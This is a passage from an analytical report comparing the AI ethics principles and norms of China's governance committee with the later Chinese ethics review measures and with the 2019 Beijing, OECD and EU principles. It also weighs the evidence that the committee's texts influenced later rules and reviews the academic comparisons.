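Concordia AI's newsletters do mention the committee, as a credential of its members. *AI Safety in China #1* introduced Zeng Yi as one of the committee's seven experts when reporting Zeng's warning to the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. A later issue did the same for Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, who had co-written an article on the risk of losing control of AI. English readers interested in AI safety were thus more likely to learn of the committee from its members' statements in 2023 than from its publications.

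The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the years from 2017 to early 2020 as a "Go-Go Era" of ambitious goals, heavy investment and "minimal regulation". The 2019 Principles fall in this period and match the description, while the Norms came after it. Matt Sheehan, who works at Carnegie, gave more weight to Party leaders than to documents like the committee's when he interpreted the Principles' vocabulary.

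### Did the ethics ever get teeth?

China finalised general rules for ethics reviews in October 2023. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reported that the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other departments issued them after a Party commission approved them. AGORA includes CSET's translation as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), this time correctly labelled "enacted".

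An organisation whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical areas must set up a review committee of at least seven people. Researchers apply to the committee with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, demand changes or refuse, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present. After approval, the committee must check the project, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end the work. Projects on a special list also need a review by outside experts. For AI, the list included systems with a strong effect on human emotions, algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous systems that pose safety risks.

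In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued separate measures for AI. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", and the final version removed this qualification. Universities, research institutes and companies may send projects to an outside service centre instead, but the same centre cannot do both the first review and the expert review.

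Ethics review committees can stop a project, but how strong a check they are is less certain. In most cases the reviewers belong to the organisation that wants to do the research. In May 2024 Concordia AI found little information on how companies and institutes were carrying out the reviews, and in 2026 it wrote that the effect of the new measures would depend on details still to come. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) shows that the government was still testing the system in selected regions in May 2026.

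Ding's remark therefore still applies to the committee's documents, which remain unenforceable. But the expectation that such aspirations would not become law has held up less well, because a compulsory procedure now backs some of the same requirements.

### Shared wording and proof of influence

The table compares the Norms with the 2023 and 2026 measures to help readers judge whether the committee's documents led to these rules. It uses the translation of the Norms from Zeng's centre, CSET's translation of the 2023 measures, and Geopolitechs' unofficial translation of the 2026 measures.

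| Subject | 2021 Norms | 2023 measures | 2026 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | "fairness, justice, harmony, safety and security" (Article 1) | "responsible innovation" (1) | "fairness, justice, harmony, safety, and responsible innovation" (1) |
| Well-being | "Enhancing the well-being of humankind" (3) | "promoting human wellbeing" (3) | "promoting human well-being" (3) |
| Privacy | "Protecting privacy and security" (3) | Data handling must follow national rules (15) | "protecting privacy and security" (3) |
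| Control | "Ensuring controllability and trustworthiness" (3) | "reliability, and controllability" (15) | "ensuring controllable and trustworthy artificial intelligence" (3) |
| Users | May refuse, leave or suspend AI at any time (3) | Measures should protect users' rights and interests (15) | Reviewers ask whether users can "control, guide, and intervene" (15) |

Most of this overlap proves little, because well-being, fairness and privacy occur in nearly every set of AI principles. Geopolitechs noted that the 2026 review criteria also broadly resemble Western frameworks.

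The two more informative matches are in Articles 1 and 3 of the 2026 measures. The list of aims in Article 1 repeats four of the Norms' terms in the same order, then adds "responsible innovation" from the 2023 measures. Article 3 keeps the five principles of the 2023 measures in nearly the same words: human well-being, the right to life, fairness and justice, reasonable control of risks, and openness. It adds two more for AI, which correspond to the headings of the Norms' third and fourth basic norms. The drafters seem to have taken the general list from the 2023 measures and added to it from the Norms, or from some other Chinese text with the same phrases. Comparing the Chinese texts would make the match firmer, but it couldn't rule out a common source.

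However, neither set of measures names the committee's documents as a basis. Both cite the national law on scientific and technological progress and a 2022 policy on science and technology ethics, and the 2026 measures also cite the 2023 measures. The omission is weak evidence against influence, because Chinese rules normally cite documents of higher rank, and an expert committee's norms have no rank. Wei Yiming, an industry expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), called the 2026 measures an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the country's ethics framework for science and technology, which is much wider than the committee's two texts. For now, influence is likely but unproven. Proof would require something like a drafting note or a statement from one of the officials involved.

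Some of the Norms' strongest provisions were also weakened or dropped in the later review rules. The Norms said people should be free to refuse an AI service or halt a system at any time, but reviewers instead assess users' ability to intervene in its "basic operation". Article 7, on the power of officials, has no clear counterpart in the review duties, which the 2026 measures assign to universities, research and medical institutions, companies and other bodies that carry out AI research and development. According to CSET, the reviews in the draft were also meant to confirm that a technology does not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The state tightened its control over developers and did much less to restrain its own use of AI, which is close to what MERICS had expected in 2021.

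## How do the documents compare with the Beijing, OECD and EU principles of 2019?

The 2019 Principles share most of their vocabulary with three sets of AI principles published in the preceding ten weeks by an EU expert group, the OECD and a research institute in Beijing. All four call for AI that is fair, transparent, safe and accountable. The 2019 Principles offer individuals less protection than the OECD and EU texts do, and they are the only one of the four with a clause on respecting each country's own approach to governing AI. Commentators disagree about how much the shared vocabulary matters.

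### The spring of 2019

- 8 April: the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presents the EU guidelines.
- 22 May: the OECD adopts its AI Principles.
- 25 May: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence releases the Beijing AI Principles.
- 8 and 9 June: ministers of the G20, a forum of the largest economies that includes China, endorse AI principles drawn from the OECD's.
- 17 June: the committee publishes the 2019 Principles.

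The EU group received more than 500 comments on its first draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

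The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, set out five principles for everyone who works with AI and five recommendations for governments in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD's 36 members and six other countries, including Brazil and Argentina, signed up to it at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It isn't legally binding, but the OECD expects the countries that adhere to it, which don't include China, to do their utmost to carry it out.

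The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* consist of 15 short principles on research and development, use, and governance. Zeng Yi, the committee member, was the lead drafter. Leading universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the document on the day it was released.

China is linked to the OECD principles through the G20. All G20 members, including China, attended the June meeting in Japan, and the ministers' statement, G20 (2019), describes the AI principles as non-binding. In the annex, the G20 "supports" the OECD's five principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments. The ministers kept the OECD's provision that those who work with AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values".

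China's representatives had therefore joined the G20's explicit statement on human rights eight days before the committee published a Chinese text without the usual term for them. That makes it less likely that the term was taboo. But a government may commit itself to little by endorsing such a phrase, since nobody took the G20 statement as a sign that China had adopted democratic values.

### The four texts side by side

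| | 2019 Principles | Beijing AI Principles | OECD AI Principles | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author and status | Expert committee under a ministry; not binding | Research institute and partners; not binding | Governments; not binding, but with an expectation of effort | Expert group set up by the Commission; not binding |
| Addressees | Everyone involved in developing AI | Those who research, build, use and govern AI | Those who deploy or operate AI, and governments | Those who develop, deploy or use AI |
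| Basis in rights | "Rights and interests of humanity" in Chinese, "human rights" in English | Human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights" | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Fundamental rights in EU law |
| Human oversight | Systems should be controllable | Systems should be controllable; people can withdraw data or leave a service | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | A separate requirement, with several models of oversight |
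| Fairness | Eliminate bias and discrimination | Make systems as fair as possible | Equality, non-discrimination and social justice | Avoid unfair bias; make AI accessible to all |
| Accountability | Divide responsibility among developers, users and beneficiaries | Make systems more traceable, auditable and accountable | Operators answer for their systems; people can challenge outcomes | Audits and accessible redress |
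| Competition and development | No data or platform monopolies; orderly competition; narrower regional gaps | No data or platform monopolies; equal opportunities for regions and industries | Encourage innovation and competition, with attention to small firms | Not among the seven requirements |
| National differences | Full respect for each country's principles and practices | No such clause; cooperation across regions | No such clause; cooperation and global technical standards | Not among the seven requirements |
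| Future advanced AI | Research the risks of "increasingly advanced AI" | Research the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | No specific provision | Not among the seven requirements |

The clause on national differences is the clearest political departure. A government could cite it to deflect foreign criticism of how it uses AI. Milder versions are common in diplomacy, and the G20 ministers wrote of taking "national needs, priorities and circumstances" into consideration. But the committee asked for "full respect" for a country's principles as well as its circumstances, which makes outside criticism harder to justify.

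### The Beijing AI Principles and more advanced AI

The Beijing text is the most similar to the 2019 Principles, as expected given Zeng's part in both. Both texts oppose data and platform monopolies, call for ethics to apply over the whole life cycle of AI, and include the Chinese leadership's slogan about a community of common destiny. The official English version of Principle 2 is softened by the phrase "as much as possible", and the Beijing text similarly says developers should make a system "as fair as possible". Zeng may have carried this phrasing over from one translation to the other.

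Some concerns in the Beijing principles are missing from the committee's text. The Beijing principles call for caution about AI applications with huge effects on employment, and for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". They also encourage continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The committee's text refers only to "increasingly advanced AI", in DigiChina's translation.

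The two passages are otherwise similar. Each calls for research into risks and then says that AI should always remain beneficial, to "society and nature" in the Beijing text and to "society" in both English versions of the committee's text. This parallel is slight evidence that the translators had a Chinese text with the word "society" in Principle 8. The committee can hardly have overlooked the more specific terms, since one of its members had led the drafting of a document containing them about three weeks earlier. Perhaps a committee under a ministry was more reluctant to use terms that many researchers then considered speculative, but this is a guess.

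The difference matters for the claim that "China" recognised the risks of superintelligence in 2019, because it was a research institute that did so, with prominent backers. The committee's wording is broad enough to include superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the committee as a whole took the idea seriously.

Press reaction to the Beijing AI Principles was mixed. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, thought they had more substance than the OECD's, partly because they acknowledged the risks of AGI. It wrongly described the OECD principles as "all single sentences". Three of the five have several parts, and the one on transparency includes a way for people to challenge decisions, which the Beijing text lacks. TechNode believed the drafters were sincere, but found the document hard to take seriously given China's surveillance of ethnic minorities.

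The law firm CMS was more hopeful. Its *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019) welcomed a willingness in Chinese policy circles to discuss privacy openly. It also quoted a news report that found the document "remarkably similar" to Western frameworks and suggested that the authorities might be ready to rethink how they used AI. A research institute's publication was weak evidence for that suggestion. TechNode was more careful, noting that the publication was "not a central government document", although the institute had the Ministry of Science and Technology's backing.

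Readers of the Beijing text had less trouble with translation. *Beijing's AI Principles* (greentfrapp, 2019), a blog post, compared the English with the Chinese and found some mistranslations but no significant difference. The post is one person's informal notes, so its finding is not conclusive.

People can also confuse the two documents. The You On AI Field Guide's *The Beijing AI Principles*, a page on a book's companion website, lists the committee's eight principles as the Beijing AI Principles. Its writer argues that harmony comes first because the drafters put the collective before the individual, but the Beijing AI Principles open with "Do Good", and harmony appears only in a later principle on cooperation. The writer also connects the document with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which are in the committee's official English preamble but not in the Beijing text. This is a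 single, obscure example, and it doesn't show that the mistake is common.

### Rights and checks in the EU guidelines

The EU expert group based its guidelines on fundamental rights already in EU law. People can assert those rights in court, even though they can't sue anyone for ignoring the guidelines. The group also wrote an assessment list that organisations can voluntarily use to check their own systems against each of the seven requirements. Volunteers tested the list from June to December 2019, and the group presented the final version in July 2020.

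The 2019 Principles have no such list, only a general call for security assessments in Principle 5. They are also not backed by a comparable body of rights.

The 2021 Norms closed part of the gap. The committee was ahead of the OECD in one respect, because it wrote in Article 3 that people should be able to halt an AI system at any time. The OECD added a similar provision only in 2024, when it revised its text so that people could override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. Like the EU guidelines, the Norms require that people know when they are dealing with AI, and the plans in Article 17 to compensate for losses partly cover what the EU group calls "redress".

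Suppose a bank uses AI to reject a loan application. Under the OECD AI Principles, the applicant should receive understandable information about the main factors and logic behind the decision, and be able to challenge it. The Norms call for the bank to disclose its use of AI and let the applicant decline the service, but no article entitles the applicant to have the decision reconsidered. The Norms therefore do more to let people avoid AI than to help those it has already treated unfairly.

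The Norms contain no assessment list either. China introduced compulsory ethics reviews in 2023 and 2026, which on paper are stricter than a voluntary questionnaire. The EU followed its guidelines with a binding AI Act in 2024. Comparing only the 2019 documents therefore gives a poor picture of how the two systems now differ.

### What academic comparisons found

The best-known early comparison is *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They coded 36 sets of principles from around the world, including the Beijing AI Principles, and found eight recurring themes, such as privacy, accountability and fairness. The more recent documents tended to cover all eight. This is good evidence that drafters in different countries choose the same topics, but it can't establish that they understand those topics in the same way. When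 Chinese documents are coded in English, the result also depends on the translation. Both English versions of the 2019 Governance Principles, for example, contain a reference to human rights that isn't in the Chinese, so anyone coding either version would record it.

Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, also reported worldwide agreement on principles like fairness and transparency. They used the official English version of the 2019 Principles and wrote a narrative survey, without coding the texts or comparing them clause by clause. Their evidence for agreement was a 2018 analysis of more than 20 sets of principles. It predates both the Beijing AI Principles and the 2019 Principles, so it can't be used to judge whether those documents fit the pattern. They also wrote that governments had not yet taken any joint multinational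 action, overlooking the OECD and G20 texts from a few months earlier. Huang Tiejun, one of the three, was a member of the committee.

*The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (2021), by Huw Roberts and colleagues, examines China's aims in international competition, economic development and social governance, and discusses ethics in that context. A later article by many of the same researchers, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (2021), compares the aims of the two governments. These articles are more useful for judging what the Chinese government wants from AI than for interpreting a particular clause.

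The most direct comparison is by Fung and Etienne (2022), in *Confucius, cyberpunk and Mr. Science*. They compared only two documents, the committee's principles and the EU guidelines, in light of each side's history and philosophy. They found that similar concepts hid different approaches to ethics, and gave the example of "privacy", whose meaning can change from one country to another. They had already objected to the "presumed consensualism" around AI principles in a 2021 preprint of the same title.

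However, they quoted the 2019 Principles with the words "as much as possible", which appear only in the official English version, so the phrase can't support any conclusion about how firmly the committee opposed bias. Their wider argument doesn't depend on it, but a single phrase can affect the findings more in a close reading of two documents than in a sample of 36.

### Do the shared words mean the same thing?

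Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found the 2019 Principles in line with other international AI principles, with more similarities than differences. But it considered "harmony" between humans and machines unique to China. Of the four texts compared here, only the two Chinese ones use the word. The committee attached no particular duty to it, however, so it is hard to identify anything harmony requires of developers that the EU guidelines don't.

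MERICS attributed the differences in meaning to the party-state's interest in stability, whereas Fung and Etienne pointed to philosophical traditions. Fung (2021), in *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?*, also treated cultural differences as the main challenge in aligning Chinese and European principles.

Politics explains the difference over privacy better than culture does. The data protection rules that MERICS described are lenient only towards the government. If Chinese culture valued privacy less, the rules would probably be lenient towards companies too.

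How far the texts converge depends on the subject. All four call for AI systems to be traceable, so that someone can later work out how a system reached a result. Engineers in Shenzhen and Stuttgart could agree on whether a system keeps adequate records, but they couldn't settle in the same way whether a police database respects human rights, because that depends on what a citizen can demand from the state. Agreement on the technical principles therefore means more than agreement on the political ones. Fung and Etienne were also more hopeful about technical standards, where they thought a shared scientific method could help the two sides work together.

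In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, including Zeng Yi, argued that mistrust between East Asia and the West comes more from misunderstanding, and less from real disagreement, than people often suppose. They added that countries can cooperate on practical matters without agreeing on abstract values, and recommended translating key documents. A good translation can clear up misunderstandings like the confusion over the Beijing AI Principles, but translation can also hide a real disagreement. The phrase "human rights" would lead an English reader comparing the 2019 Principles with the OECD text to think the two sides were closer than they were.
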